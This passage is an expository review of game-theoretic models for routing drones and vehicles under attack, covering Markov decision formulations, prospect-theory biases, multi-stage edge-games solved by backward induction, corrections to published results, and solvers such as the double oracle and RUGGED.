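The operator's problem is now a Markov decision process, a model in which each choice leads to the next state by chance and the chances depend only on the current state and the choice. The states are the vertices. If the drone is at i and heads for k, it arrives safely with probability 1 − x_k p_k, and otherwise the operator pays t_a and starts again at the origin O. Let E(i) be the shortest expected time from i to the destination and t(i,k) the flying time from i to k. Then E(i) is the smallest value, over all next vertices k, of

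t(i,k) + (1 − x_k p_k) E(k) + x_k p_k (t_a + E(O)).

Standard methods solve such equations by improving a first guess step by step. Sanjab and colleagues point out that a full plan specifies a next vertex even for vertices the drone will never visit, so many plans lead to the same route. Their graph allows 216 plans but only 18 routes, so it is enough to calculate the expected time for each route and choose the best. This works on small graphs, but a graph with ten rows of three danger points each would have 59,049 routes.

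The attacker's best probabilities are harder to find, because a slight change in them can make the operator switch routes. A trial-and-error search, which may miss his best mix, put him at vertex 5 with probability 0.48, at 8 with 0.31 and at 9 with 0.21. The operator's best reply is path 12, which passes vertices 3, 6 and 9. He never attacks 3 or 6, and at 9 she loses a drone on about 8% of her passes (0.21 × 0.4). Her expected time is about 23, roughly 5 units more than if he always attacked from the best single vertex.

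Sanjab and colleagues consider only fixed routes for the operator. They argue that she would gain nothing by choosing among routes at random. This is true if she moves last and knows the attacker's probabilities, because at least one route is then as good as any mix. They also call the result a saddle point, but on their own data the attacker would gain by deviating. If the attacker learns that she always flies path 12 and attacks only at vertex 9, the expected delivery time rises from 23 to 34.9.

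| What each side knows | Route | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows the attacked vertex | 2, 6, 8 | 18.1 |
| The operator knows the attacker's probabilities | 3, 6, 9 | 23.0 |
| The attacker knows the operator's probabilities | A mix of five routes | 27.7 at worst |
| The attacker knows the operator's route | 3, 6, 9 | 34.9 |

The 23 comes from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from its cost formula and data. No other fixed route does better than 34.9 against an attacker who knows it. The mix in the third row sends 35% of deliveries past 3, 5 and 9, 15% past 3, 6 and 9, 20% past 3, 6 and 7, 20% past 2, 6 and 7, and 10% past 3, 6 and 8. It is calculated for an operator who stays on the route she has drawn until a drone gets through. The mix does worse than path 12 if the attacker keeps to his published probabilities, so randomizing puts her at a disadvantage when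 she already knows what he will do. When others can watch a daily delivery service, the attacker can usually learn its routes, while the operator does not know his plans.

Fixed routes are also vulnerable on larger maps when attacks happen on edges. Černý and colleagues simulated supply runs from Kramatorsk to Niu-York, near the front line in eastern Ukraine. Against their strongest attacker, runs on a fixed route chosen to avoid the most exposed segments succeeded about 20% of the time, while runs that followed the randomized plan succeeded more than 70% of the time.

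The 2019 model also assumes that the attacker's position is drawn anew for every pass, so the operator learns nothing from a lost drone about where he is. Take the earlier danger point with p = 0.8, ten minutes out, and an attacker who is there with probability one half. If he draws his position anew for every flight, the expected delay is (0.4/0.6) × 15 = 10 minutes. If he draws once and then stays, it is half of 60, or 30 minutes. In that case the operator can be sure after the first loss that he is there, and she would do well to change her route, but the model does not let her use what she has learned.

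### Target times and misjudged risks

Both papers also cover the case where the two sides are not fully rational. They use prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on how people choose between gambles. It departs from ordinary averages because people judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more. People also treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller.

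For a drone service, a natural reference point is the promised delivery time, such as the 30 minutes that Amazon advertised. In the 2019 paper, the operator's subjective gain from a delivery x units early is x^0.6, and her loss from one x units late is 2.5 x^0.6. The loss from arriving 5 units late (6.6) is therefore larger than the gain from arriving 10 units early (4.0). Because the exponent is below 1, each additional unit of lateness adds less to the loss, and arriving 20 units late feels only a little more than twice as bad as arriving 5 units late. An operator who expects to be late anyway will therefore gamble on a risky short route.

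The 2017 paper models misjudged probabilities with a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec. A player perceives a probability p as exp(−(−ln p)^γ), where γ is the rationality parameter. At γ = 1 the player perceives probabilities accurately, and as γ falls the perceived probabilities move closer together.

| γ | Perceived value of 0.2 | Perceived value of 0.5 | Perceived value of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
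| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

At γ = 0.1 the vendor hardly distinguishes the deadliest danger point from the mildest, so she decides almost entirely by distance and takes the shortest path with probability 0.94. When γ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for both players, the expected delivery time rises by 11%.

The vendor's fear of being late has a similar effect in the 2017 simulation. When the loss multiplier rises from 1 to 10, her probability of taking the shortest path rises from 0.51 to 0.81, and deliveries take longer on average. Her target delivery time is 30, and by the edge times printed in the paper, only the three routes that take 27 can meet it. All three pass through vertex 8, where the attacker waits. On these numbers, even a perfectly rational vendor would miss the target, although Sanjab and colleagues conclude that subjective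 judgement makes her miss it. An attacker who spends half his time at vertex 8 and a quarter each at vertices 7 and 9 keeps the average delivery time at 33 or more, whatever she does.

The 2017 version averages the delivery time using the distorted probability, then compares the result with the target. The 2019 version applies prospect theory to each possible delivery time separately (no drone lost, one lost, two lost and so on). It distorts the probability of doing at least that well or that badly, as later versions of the theory require. Each player then values the outcomes in its own way, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

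In the 2019 simulation, when both players are biased, the effect on expected delivery time depends on the target time. At a target of 15, the expected delivery time is about 21.3, which is 7.5% below the fully rational result. At a target of 30, it is about 26.3, which is 14.4% above. When the target is very low, every possible delivery is late, so the operator takes the risk of using the shortest path. The attacker counts every late delivery as a gain and avoids risk by spreading his attacks over vertices 7, 8 and 9, since every route must pass one of them. This makes an attack on the shortest path less likely. At high targets, he attacks more aggressively, and the operator chooses routes that seem safer but take longer.

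So irrationality does not always hurt the operator, although Sanjab and colleagues find that it usually does. In *Prospect Theoretic Approach to Pursuit-Evasion Differential Games*, Wang, Yang and Wang (2026) find that misjudged risks help the pursuer in some cases and the evader in others, and that some captures become possible only because the players are irrational.

To separate the operator's errors from the attacker's, Sanjab and colleagues also ran the 2019 game with a fully rational attacker who knows the operator's biases. At γ = 0.25, the operator's deliveries take 21.5% longer than in the fully rational game. The attacker concentrates on vertices 5 and 8 because he expects her to misjudge them. If she is instead rational and takes the best reply, her expected delivery time is about 19.5, which is 30.3% below the biased operator's and less than the 23 she gets when both sides are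 rational.

The loss multiplier has opposite effects in the two papers. In the 2017 paper, a stronger aversion to being late made deliveries slower. In the 2019 paper, with the rational attacker, raising the multiplier from 1 to 5 reduced the excess delay from 4.1% to 1.3%. The papers differ in the graph, the cost formula, the valuation and the attacker's rationality, so it is hard to say which difference reverses the effect. A planner can't assume that either result holds on another map.

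It is also debatable whether choosing a route with a longer average delivery time is a mistake. Suppose a medicine has to arrive within 30 minutes. One route takes 20 minutes but loses the drone half the time, so its average under a persistent threat is 35 minutes. Another route is safe but takes 32 minutes. The safe route has the better average but always misses the deadline, while the risky one meets it half the time. An operator who takes the risk has understood her task well, so caring about the deadline may not be an error, whereas misjudging an 80% danger as 42% clearly is.

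### Chosen parameters and measured ones

All these results come from simulations with chosen parameters, not from measurements of drone operators. Sanjab and colleagues include psychology because people design the rules a drone follows, even if the drone then flies by itself. Human psychology could plausibly affect the target time and the guesses at p_n. It would less plausibly affect the choice among 18 routes, which a computer can make without bias once it has those numbers.

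Other researchers have measured the same parameters in experiments, mostly with gambles for money. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers. Brown, Imai and colleagues combined 607 estimates of the loss multiplier in a paper in the *Journal of Economic Literature*.

| Parameter | 2017 simulation | 2019 simulation | Measured average |
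|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to probabilities (1 = accurate) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5, varied from 0.25 to 0.9 | 0.68 |
| Loss multiplier | 5, varied from 1 to 10 | 2.5, varied from 1 to 5 | 1.96 |
| Exponent for gains | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Exponent for losses | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.71 |

The 2019 values are fairly close to the averages, while the 2017 values are mostly further off. The 11% compares a nearly accurate vendor with one far less sensitive to risk than the average person. The averages are a weak guide to any particular operator. Imai and colleagues found wide variation between studies and could explain only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity to probabilities, even after allowing for how each study was done.

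*Network defense and behavioral biases* (Woods, Abdallah and colleagues, 2021), a computer security study, is the closest thing to a laboratory test. In it, 91 students spread 24 units of defence over the edges of small networks, against a computerized attacker that saw the allocation and took the weakest path. The researchers measured each student's sensitivity separately, using Prelec's formula. A fifth of the students scored 0.95 or more, and another fifth scored below 0.64. Many also made errors that misjudged probabilities cannot explain. In the three networks where all paths shared one edge, about 40% of the students put less defence on that edge than even a very low sensitivity would justify. Some divided their units evenly, and others preferred to stop the attacker as early or as late as possible, habits that the drone models do not include.

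In a newer experiment, reported in *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 online workers defend one node of a six-node network in each of 40 rounds, against a program that learned from its own results. The workers were more likely to defend the same node again after a success than after a failure, but automated defenders did not show this pattern. Aref and colleagues consider the workers' behavior consistent with prospect theory but did not estimate the theory's parameters. A vendor with the same habit would tend to repeat a route after a successful delivery, so an attacker who noticed could wait on that route.

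## What happens when an attack unfolds while the vehicle is on an edge?

At a danger point, a single random draw decides whether the drone gets past, but some attacks on vehicles last much longer. Banik's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Modeling in Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), describes one attacker who replaces the messages a vehicle receives and another who feeds false data to its sensors so that it detects obstacles that are not there. Either attack can continue for as long as the vehicle is on the road. The defender can check for such an attack, for instance by asking roadside equipment to confirm an obstacle, but every check uses energy, bandwidth or time.

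The edge-game of Banik and Bopardikar is a model of this situation. Each time step on the edge is a stage, and longer edges have more of them. The attacker decides whether to attack and the defender whether to switch on her countermeasure. They choose simultaneously, and both learn the result before the next stage. Once the countermeasure has caught an attack and disabled it for good, the game has reached its stopping state. (A variant requires several detections.)

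Banik and Bopardikar compare the edge-game to a war of attrition in reverse. In a war of attrition, both sides keep taking losses until one gives up. The edge-game ends only when both sides act in the same stage.

Theorists also use "stopping" more broadly. In *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) call a game stopping if it is certain to end whatever the players do, even if nobody can say when. With ten players, no algorithm can decide for every such game whether there is a Nash equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within a chosen range. The edge-game is far easier because it has two players with opposite interests and a fixed last stage.

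### The cost of one stage

Banik and Bopardikar use the following costs in their numerical example.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 30 | 30 |
| Do not defend | 70 | 10 |

The 10 is the defender's mobility cost for travelling one stage with no attack and no countermeasure. Using the countermeasure adds 20, for a total of 30. An undetected attack raises the cost of the stage to 70. Both entries in the top row are 30 because Banik and Bopardikar assume that defending costs the same whatever the attacker does, so a detected attack does no damage.

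The defender's strategy depends on the order of the three numbers. If an undetected attack cost less than a defended stage, she would not defend in the last stage. She might still defend earlier, because detecting an attack also protects later stages. If the countermeasure were free, she would always leave it on.

On an edge with only one stage, the defender should always defend. She then loses exactly 30, whereas without the countermeasure she could lose 70. The attacker can keep her expected loss from falling below 30 by attacking with probability at least 1/3, because an undefended stage has an expected loss of 10 + 60q when he attacks with probability q. Banik and Bopardikar describe the equilibrium as unique, which is true in all earlier stages, but in the last stage he can use any attack probability from 1/3 to 1, because he gets 30 whether or not he attacks.

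### Working backwards from the end of the edge

With more than one stage, the outcome of the current stage affects later ones, so the usual method is to solve the last stage first and work backwards. Let V be the expected cost of the remaining stages, provided the attack is still possible. Three of the four outcomes in the current stage lead to those later stages, so each adds V. The fourth, detection, ends the game and adds nothing.

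| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 30 | 30 + V |
| Do not defend | 70 + V | 10 + V |

When two stages remain, V is the 30 from the last stage, and the matrix has 30 and 60 in the top row and 100 and 40 in the bottom row. No entry is a saddle point, so both sides must randomize. If the defender defends with probability p, her expected cost is 30p + 100(1 − p) when the attacker attacks and 60p + 40(1 − p) when he waits. Setting these equal gives 100 − 70p = 40 + 20p, so p = 2/3 and the expected cost is 53.3. If the attacker attacks with probability q, her expected cost is 60 − 30q when she defends and 40 + 60q when she does not. These are equal at q = 2/9, where both are also 53.3.

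The same calculation works for any V, and it is easiest to follow as a balance of gains and losses. An attack that goes undetected gains the attacker 60, the difference between 70 and 10. An attack that the defender detects loses him V, because he would have had the later stages if he had waited. He is indifferent when 60(1 − p) = Vp, so the defender should defend with probability

p = 60 / (60 + V).

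For the defender, switching on the countermeasure saves 40 + V if there is an attack, and wastes 20 if there is not. She is indifferent when (40 + V)q = 20(1 − q), so the attacker should attack with probability

q = 20 / (60 + V).

The expected cost of the current stage and all later ones is 10 + V + 20p, which equals 10 + V + 1200/(60 + V). This total becomes V for the previous stage, and the calculation repeats back to the start of the edge.

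| Stages left, including this one | V (cost of the later stages) | Chance of defending | Chance of attacking | Expected cost from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 33% | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 67% | 22% | 53.3 |
| 3 | 53.3 | 53% | 18% | 73.9 |
| 4 | 73.9 | 45% | 15% | 92.9 |
| 5 | 92.9 | 39% | 13% | 110.7 |
| 6 | 110.7 | 35% | 12% | 127.8 |

A vehicle on a six-stage edge starts in the bottom row and moves up one row per stage until it arrives or the defender detects the attack. The last entry in each row is also the value of a whole edge of that length.

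For other matrices, let c be the cost of a defended stage, m the mobility cost and L the cost of an undetected attack. Then p = (L − m)/(L − m + V) and q = (c − m)/(L − m + V). With V held fixed, a more expensive countermeasure makes the attacker attack more often but does not change how often the defender defends. This is because each side's probabilities have to balance the other side's gains and losses, not its own.

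### Why both sides become more active near the end

An attacker caught in the first of six stages loses the other five, which are worth 110.7 to him. If he is caught with two stages left, he loses 30, and if he is caught in the last stage, he loses nothing. The risk of detection therefore deters him strongly early on the edge, and the defender can leave the countermeasure off about two thirds of the time. As the end approaches he has less to lose, so she has to defend more often to deter him.

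The attacker holds back for a similar reason. Catching him early saves the defender so much that even a small chance of an attack justifies the 20 she loses by using the countermeasure. If he attacked more often than that, she would defend in every early stage.

On this matrix, the equilibrium schedule, in which the probability of using the countermeasure rises along the edge, gives the defender a cost of 127.8. If she used the same probability in all six stages, the best choice would be roughly 55%, and her cost would be about 153. A constant probability leaves the end of the edge too exposed and wastes countermeasures at the start, when the attacker is reluctant to act. Leaving the countermeasure on throughout would give a cost of 180 against an attacker who waited.

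Inspection games show the same pattern. An inspector has a few inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the game ends when she catches a violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves such games with a chain of two-by-two tables, as in the edge-game. Suppose the inspector has one inspection left, the other side plans one violation, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from succeeding. If n periods remain, with n at least 2, the paper's formulas give a probability of 1/(n + 1) for both inspecting and violating, which is 1/6 with five periods left and 1/3 with two. The inspector waits because she has only one inspection, whereas the vehicle can defend in every stage but waits because each defence costs 20.

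Von Stengel also warns that working backwards normally assumes both players know what happened in every earlier stage, but an inspector may not know whether a violation took place while she was absent. This matters less in the edge-game because the defender's rule depends only on how many stages remain and whether she has already disabled the attack. An undetected attack in stage two has already done its damage and does not change her best choice in stage three. Cases in which the defender's ignorance also restricts what the attacker can do are harder and need a separate analysis.

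### How the cost grows with the length of the edge

Each extra stage in the table adds less than the one before, with increases of 23.3, 20.6, 19.0, 17.8 and 17.0. A longer edge gives the attacker more opportunities but also more to lose, so he is less likely to use each one.

The effect is clearest when the mobility cost is zero. The matrix then has 30 and 30 in the top row and 70 and 0 in the bottom row, and each extra stage adds 2100/(70 + V) to the value. Squaring shows what this does over many stages:

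(70 + V + 2100/(70 + V))² = (70 + V)² + 4200 + a small remainder.

The quantity (70 + V)² grows by about 4200 per stage, so the value V after n stages is roughly √(4900 + 4200n) − 70. The exact values for one to six stages are 30, 51, 68.4, 83.5, 97.2 and 109.8. The value is about 586 for 100 stages and about 1,230 for 400, so making an edge four times as long only about doubles the value. Banik and Bopardikar obtain the square root by treating the stages as a continuous curve. Their formula, which starts the curve at the last stage, gives 106 for six stages.

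With a mobility cost of 10, each extra stage adds 10 + 1200/(60 + V). The second term shrinks toward zero as V grows, so the value eventually rises by about 10 per stage. Banik and Bopardikar say that growth is slower than linear when the mobility cost is small enough. This describes short and medium edges fairly well, but any mobility cost above zero eventually makes the growth linear.

They also prove that as an edge gets longer, the probabilities of defending and attacking in its first stage approach zero. The decline is gradual, since by the formulas above, the chance of defending in the first stage drops to 10% only when the edge has nearly 40 stages.

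### Who pays for the rest of the edge after a detection?

The 2020 recursion adds no further cost after the defender detects an attack, even though the vehicle must still drive to the end of the edge. Suppose the defender detects an attack in the first of six stages. The total cost is then 30, whereas a vehicle on the same edge with no attacker incurs 10 in each stage, or 60 in total. The recursion therefore treats a vehicle that detects an attack immediately as better off than one that is never attacked.

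Banik and Bopardikar call the 10 the cost of motion and charge it in every stage of an edge that nobody attacks, so it should apply after a detection too. The rule could be defended if the 10 stood for something that only the threat causes. Adding 10 to the entry for a detected attack for each stage left after the detection corrects this. With two stages left, the matrix becomes 40 and 60 in the top row and 100 and 40 in the bottom row. The defender then defends with probability 3/4 instead of 2/3, and the value is 55 instead of 53.3.

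| Stages left | Value, nothing charged after detection | Value, 10 per remaining stage | Chance of defending, nothing charged | Chance of defending, 10 per stage | Chance of attacking, nothing charged | Chance of attacking, 10 per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 67% | 75% | 22% | 25% |
| 3 | 73.9 | 77.6 | 53% | 63% | 18% | 21% |
| 4 | 92.9 | 98.8 | 45% | 56% | 15% | 19% |
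| 5 | 110.7 | 118.9 | 39% | 51% | 13% | 17% |
| 6 | 127.8 | 138.2 | 35% | 47% | 12% | 16% |

After the correction, both probabilities still rise towards the end of the edge, the defender is still three times as likely to act as the attacker, and the last stage is the same. With six stages, the values change by only 8%, but behaviour early in the edge changes more. The attacker attacks about a third more often in the first stage because he now loses less when detected. He forgoes the damage he could still have done, but no longer loses the vehicle's ordinary travel costs, which the defender incurs in any case.

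The correction also removes an odd feature of the 2020 recursion. Suppose every stage took longer, raising all four entries by 100. This should not affect the choice between defending and not defending, because the increase is the same whatever anyone does. Under the 2020 rule, the chance of defending in the first of two stages would fall from 67% to 32%, because detection would reduce the defender's future cost by 130 instead of 30. With the correction, it stays at 75%.

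The corrected value splits neatly into two parts. One is the ordinary travel cost of 10n, and the other is the extra cost that the threat causes, X. For one to six stages, X is 20, 35, 47.6, 58.8, 68.9 and 78.2. Each extra stage adds 1200/(60 + X), so X grows with the square root of the length, as the whole value did when the mobility cost was zero. A good approximation for the total is

10n + √(3600 + 2400n) − 60,

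which gives 134 for six stages, against an exact value of 138.2.

Without the correction, the value also rises by about 10 per stage in the long run, but the part caused by the threat grows much more slowly, logarithmically, so the gap widens on long edges. At 100 stages, the corrected value is about 1,440 and the uncorrected 2020 value is about 1,250. The difference in behaviour is even larger, since with the correction the chance of defending in the first stage does not fall to 10% until the edge has almost 150 stages.

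Banik's thesis adopts the correction by adding the mobility cost of all remaining stages to the entry for a detected attack. His values of 77.63 for an edge of three stages and 138.19 for one of six match the table. He also gives an approximate formula with a square-root term and a linear term, which is the right form for the corrected game. But the square-root term comes from the case without mobility costs, so the formula is too high on short edges. For six stages it gives at least 156, compared with 138.19. Banik reports that the error shrinks as the number of stages grows.

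He finds that the mobility cost affects the value more than the damage from an undetected attack does. In the corrected recursion, raising that damage from 70 to 130 increases the value of a six-stage edge from 138.2 to 151.3, because the defender defends more often and the attacker attacks less. Doubling the mobility cost to 20 instead, while a defended stage still costs 30, increases the value to 164. The threat then adds 44 rather than 78, because defending a stage costs only 10 more than ordinary travel, but the unavoidable travel cost rises from 60 to 120.

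The thesis's formula for the total payoff contains a slip. It sets the cost of each stage after a detection to 30, the entry for a detected attack, although the text beside it describes this as the mobility cost. With 30, detecting an attack would not reduce the defender's later costs, she would defend in every stage, and the values would be 90 for three stages and 180 for six. The printed values of 77.63 and 138.19 show that Banik's calculations used 10.

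## How do the edge results combine into a choice of route?

The value of an edge-game is the loss the defender should expect on an edge where the attacker is waiting. She doesn't know which edge that is when she sets out, so she chooses her route in a second game, which Banik and Bopardikar call the meta-game. She picks a route and he picks an edge at the same time, and the game's table has a row for every route and a column for every edge.

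The attacker may attack on only one edge. Banik defends this restriction by arguing that a defender who has just detected an attack becomes more vigilant or changes her route, so the attacker would gain little from further attacks on the same route. He adds that dropping the restriction would only make the table larger.

### Three vertices and two routes

In the published example, a direct edge of six stages joins the origin to the destination. The other route goes through one middle vertex and has two legs of three stages each. Every stage has the same costs as in the edge-game above (30 for defending, 70 for an undetected attack, 10 for plain travel), so either route costs 60 if nobody attacks. Under the 2020 rule, the value of the edge-game is 127.8 on the direct edge and 73.9 on each leg.

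| | Attack on the direct edge | Attack on the first leg | Attack on the second leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 127.8 | 60 | 60 |
| Two-leg route | 60 | 103.9 or 147.8 | 103.9 or 147.8 |

The paper can be read to give either number in the bottom row. Banik and Bopardikar first define the cost of an edge as its edge-game value if the attacker is on it and its mobility cost otherwise. Under that definition, the defender's cost is 73.9 on the attacked leg and 30 on the other, or 103.9 in total. Later they weight every edge by its edge-game value, and their formula for the table adds up the weights along the route. Applied literally, that formula gives 73.9 on both legs, or 147.8 in total.

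Let p be the probability of taking the direct route. The defender's average loss from an attack on the direct edge is 60 + 67.8p. If she incurs the edge-game value only on the attacked leg, her average loss from an attack on a leg is 60 + 43.9(1 − p). Both losses equal 86.6 at p = 0.39. If she incurs the edge-game value on both legs, her average loss from an attack on a leg becomes 60 + 87.8(1 − p), and the solution moves to p = 0.56 with a value of 98.3. The same calculation works with the corrected edge values from Banik's thesis, 138.2 and 77.6.

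| Where the defender pays the edge-game value | Edge values | Probability of the direct route | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the attacked leg only | 2020 | 0.39 | 86.6 |
| On both legs | 2020 | 0.56 | 98.3 |
| On the attacked leg only | Corrected | 0.38 | 89.6 |
| On both legs | Corrected | 0.55 | 102.9 |

The 2020 text says that the defender is more likely to take the direct route, which agrees with 0.56. The thesis repeats the sentence, but the solution printed beside it gives the direct route 0.3786 and the two-leg route 0.6214, exactly what follows from charging only the attacked leg. The attacker's printed probabilities are 0.3786 for the direct edge and 0.3107 for each leg. So the direct edge is his likeliest single target, although he is on one of the two legs most of the time. (Only the total for the legs matters. He could put all of his 0.6214 on one leg and do equally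 well.)

Counting the cost of an attack only on the attacked leg fits the one-attack rule. A cost of 147.8 would require an attacker on each leg, whereas the direct route faces only one. If a defender relies on the mistaken figure and takes the direct route with probability 0.56, and the attacker waits there, her average cost is 98.3, which is 11.6 more than necessary.

The defender prefers the two-leg route because the attacker can reach only half of it, so the result depends on how the graph is drawn. If someone marks a vertex halfway along the direct edge, that route also becomes two legs of three stages. The defender then splits her trips evenly and the value drops from 86.6 to 82.0, although the road itself has not changed. The model is therefore meaningful only if each vertex marks a place the attacker cannot follow the vehicle past, such as the boundary of a radio transmitter's range.

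In both texts, the direct route becomes less likely as the damage from an undetected attack increases. However, the paper reports that a higher mobility cost makes the direct route more likely, while the thesis reports the opposite. The difference comes from how they treat detections. Under the 2020 rule, a detection spares the defender the travel costs for the rest of the edge. This saving is largest on a long edge with expensive stages. Raising the mobility cost from 0 to 20 increases the direct route's probability from 0.38 to 0.40 with the saving and decreases it from 0.38 to 0.37 without it.

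Under the cost table, the defender avoids a route with many more stages than the others, although both texts claim that she favours it. If the direct edge has five stages and each leg of the two-leg route has one, the direct route costs at least 50 and the two-leg route at most 40, so she never goes direct.

### The shortest-path shortcut

Because the number of routes can double with every added vertex, Banik and Bopardikar propose a heuristic, a quick method without a guarantee. It uses each edge's edge-game value as its length and finds the shortest path with Dijkstra's algorithm. The defender always takes this route, and her cost is the highest the attacker can cause by choosing one edge on it.

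In the three-vertex example, the heuristic compares 127.8 for the direct edge with 147.8 for the two legs and chooses the direct edge. Against an attacker who knows this, her loss is 127.8. Always taking the two legs would reduce it to 103.9. The heuristic's loss is 41 units above the equilibrium loss, with about 24 due to choosing the wrong fixed route and 17 due to not randomising.

The heuristic errs in this direction because it adds up edge values as if the attacker were on every edge at once. Edge values grow more slowly than length over short and medium distances, so this sum favours a few long edges, even though the vehicle has reason to prefer many short ones when the attacker can strike only once. The heuristic made the same error on a larger, sparse graph with ten vertices, where it returned the single edge from vertex 1 to vertex 10, whereas the equilibrium most often sent the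 vehicle through vertex 4.

To measure the gap more generally, Banik and Bopardikar scattered vertices at random over a square, joined them by edges, and made the number of stages on each edge proportional to its length. For each graph size, they did this 100 times with sparse graphs, whose vertices have two or three neighbours on average, and 100 times with complete graphs, which join every pair of vertices.

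| Vertices | Sparse: equilibrium cost ÷ heuristic cost | Sparse: time ratio | Complete: equilibrium cost ÷ heuristic cost | Complete: time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 122 | 0.87 | 145 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 123 | 0.84 | 174 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 128 | 0.84 | 175 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 143 | 0.84 | 99 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 133 | 0.85 | 257 |
| 14 | 0.96 | 105 | 0.84 | 696 |

The equilibrium saves 4% to 12% on sparse graphs and around 15% on complete ones, but takes roughly 100 to 700 times as long to compute. The thesis repeats the comparison and reports larger savings, of 8% to 17% on sparse graphs and 18% to 23% on complete ones, with the equilibrium taking about 110 to 770 times as long.

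The defender always minimises expected cost, so her attitude to risk is the same on sparse and complete graphs. Banik and Bopardikar describe her as risk-seeking on sparse graphs, because she uses the heuristic's route more often there, and as risk-averse on complete ones. The difference arises because she has fewer other routes on a sparse graph. If there were only one route, the two methods would give the same result.

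A planner who wants one fixed route can find the best one without the heuristic's error. The threat cost of an edge is its edge-game value minus its mobility cost, which is 67.8 for the direct edge and 43.9 for a leg. The planner picks a limit, deletes every edge whose threat cost exceeds it, finds the remaining route with the lowest mobility cost, and adds the limit to that cost. The planner repeats this with each edge's threat cost as the limit and keeps the route with the smallest total, which takes at most one shortest-path calculation per edge. In the example, a limit of 43.9 gives 103.9 and a limit of 67.8 gives 127.8, so the planner chooses the two legs.

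### Edge probabilities in place of a list of routes

The long computing times come from building the table, which the defender does not need. An attack on edge e adds the threat cost d_e if she crosses e and nothing otherwise, whatever else is on her route. She can therefore use the flow program with travel costs. Its unknowns are the probability f_e of crossing each edge e and the expected loss v from the attack.

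In the example, the mobility cost is 60 on either route, so only v matters. The direct edge has a capacity of 1/67.8 and the two-leg route 1/43.9. These add up to 1/26.6, so v = 26.6. Adding the mobility cost gives 86.6, the same value as before.

A complete graph of 14 vertices whose edges all point forward has 4,096 routes from the first vertex to the last, but the flow program has only 92 unknowns, one for each of the 91 edges and one for v. With 30 vertices, the program has 436 unknowns, while the table would need about 268 million rows. The one-attack game can therefore be solved without the heuristic even when there are too many routes to list. The heuristic's remaining advantage is that Dijkstra's algorithm is faster than a linear program, which might matter on a small computer aboard a vehicle.

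The program would not work if the defender incurred the edge-game value on both legs, because an attack on the first leg would then also raise the cost of the second. The damage from that attack would depend on the rest of the route.

The method still works with several attacks if their losses add up. An attacker who can strike on k edges does best to choose the k edges with the largest d_e f_e, and a linear program can minimise the sum of the k largest values. Problems arise when losses interact, as they do with police checkpoints and lost drones. Losses would also interact if one attacker could strike on successive edges until the defender caught him, because the threat on the second edge would depend on what happened on the first.

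### Growing the table a few routes at a time

Researchers mostly solve such games with the double oracle, which adds best replies to a small table. On the three-vertex example it needs only two rounds. The table starts with the direct route and an attack on the direct edge, at a cost of 127.8. The defender's best reply is the two-leg route, at a cost of 60, and the attacker's best reply to that is an attack on the first leg. The table now has two routes and two edges, and its solution is the equilibrium found above, with a value of 86.6. An attack on the second leg would gain the attacker nothing more, so the method stops without adding that column.

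This approach works well when only a few strategies matter. Černý and colleagues note that equilibria on real road networks often use few routes and attack plans. In a game with one attack, at least one optimal mix uses no more routes than there are edges to attack. On the 14-vertex complete graph, that is at most 91 of the 4,096 routes.

That reassurance does not apply when finding a best reply is itself hard. Jain and colleagues faced this problem in the Mumbai game, where they proved that finding the best placement of checkpoints is NP-hard, as is finding the traveller's best route.

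An earlier method called RANGER, by Tsai and colleagues, tried to avoid the problem with a flow-like program that stores only the probability of a checkpoint on each edge. It estimates the chance of catching a traveller by adding those probabilities along the path. Jain and colleagues built a small network where this estimate is wrong. Three parallel edges lead from the start to a target worth 1, and a single edge leads from there to a target worth 2. The police have two checkpoints. RANGER puts a checkpoint on each parallel edge with probability 3/5 and on the last edge with probability 1/5, and calculates that a traveller heading for the second target is caught 4/5 of the time. No real placement of two checkpoints achieves this. Whenever one is on the last edge, the other is on a parallel edge, so the two chances overlap and the true figure is at most 3/5. The police then lose at least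 0.8 on average, whereas they would lose only 0.44 with the best mix of placements.

Jain and colleagues could make the error as large as they liked by raising the value of the second target. The error was also large on ordinary maps. In 30 trials on a Mumbai street graph with 45 vertices, RANGER gave a wrong answer 90% of the time, with an average error of 215 on targets worth 500 on average.

RUGGED is a double oracle algorithm that solves an integer program for each best response. It finds exact solutions, but its running time rises steeply with the number of checkpoints.

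| Vertices in the Mumbai graph | 1 checkpoint | 2 checkpoints | 3 checkpoints | 4 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 second | 6 seconds | 23 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 129 | 7 seconds | 33 seconds | 8 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 252 | 17 seconds | 10 minutes | 34 minutes | 9.5 hours |

On the largest graph, the traveller has at least 10¹² paths and the police have about 10¹⁰ ways to place four checkpoints, so the full table is too large to write out. RUGGED spends nearly all of its time finding best replies, since solving the small table is quick. It produces an upper and a lower bound as it runs, so a user can stop early. In one test on a complete graph of 50 vertices, it came within 1% of the largest payoff after 210 rounds and needed 310 for the exact answer. Starting it with placements based on a minimum cut did not make it noticeably faster.

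### Solvers of 2025 and 2026

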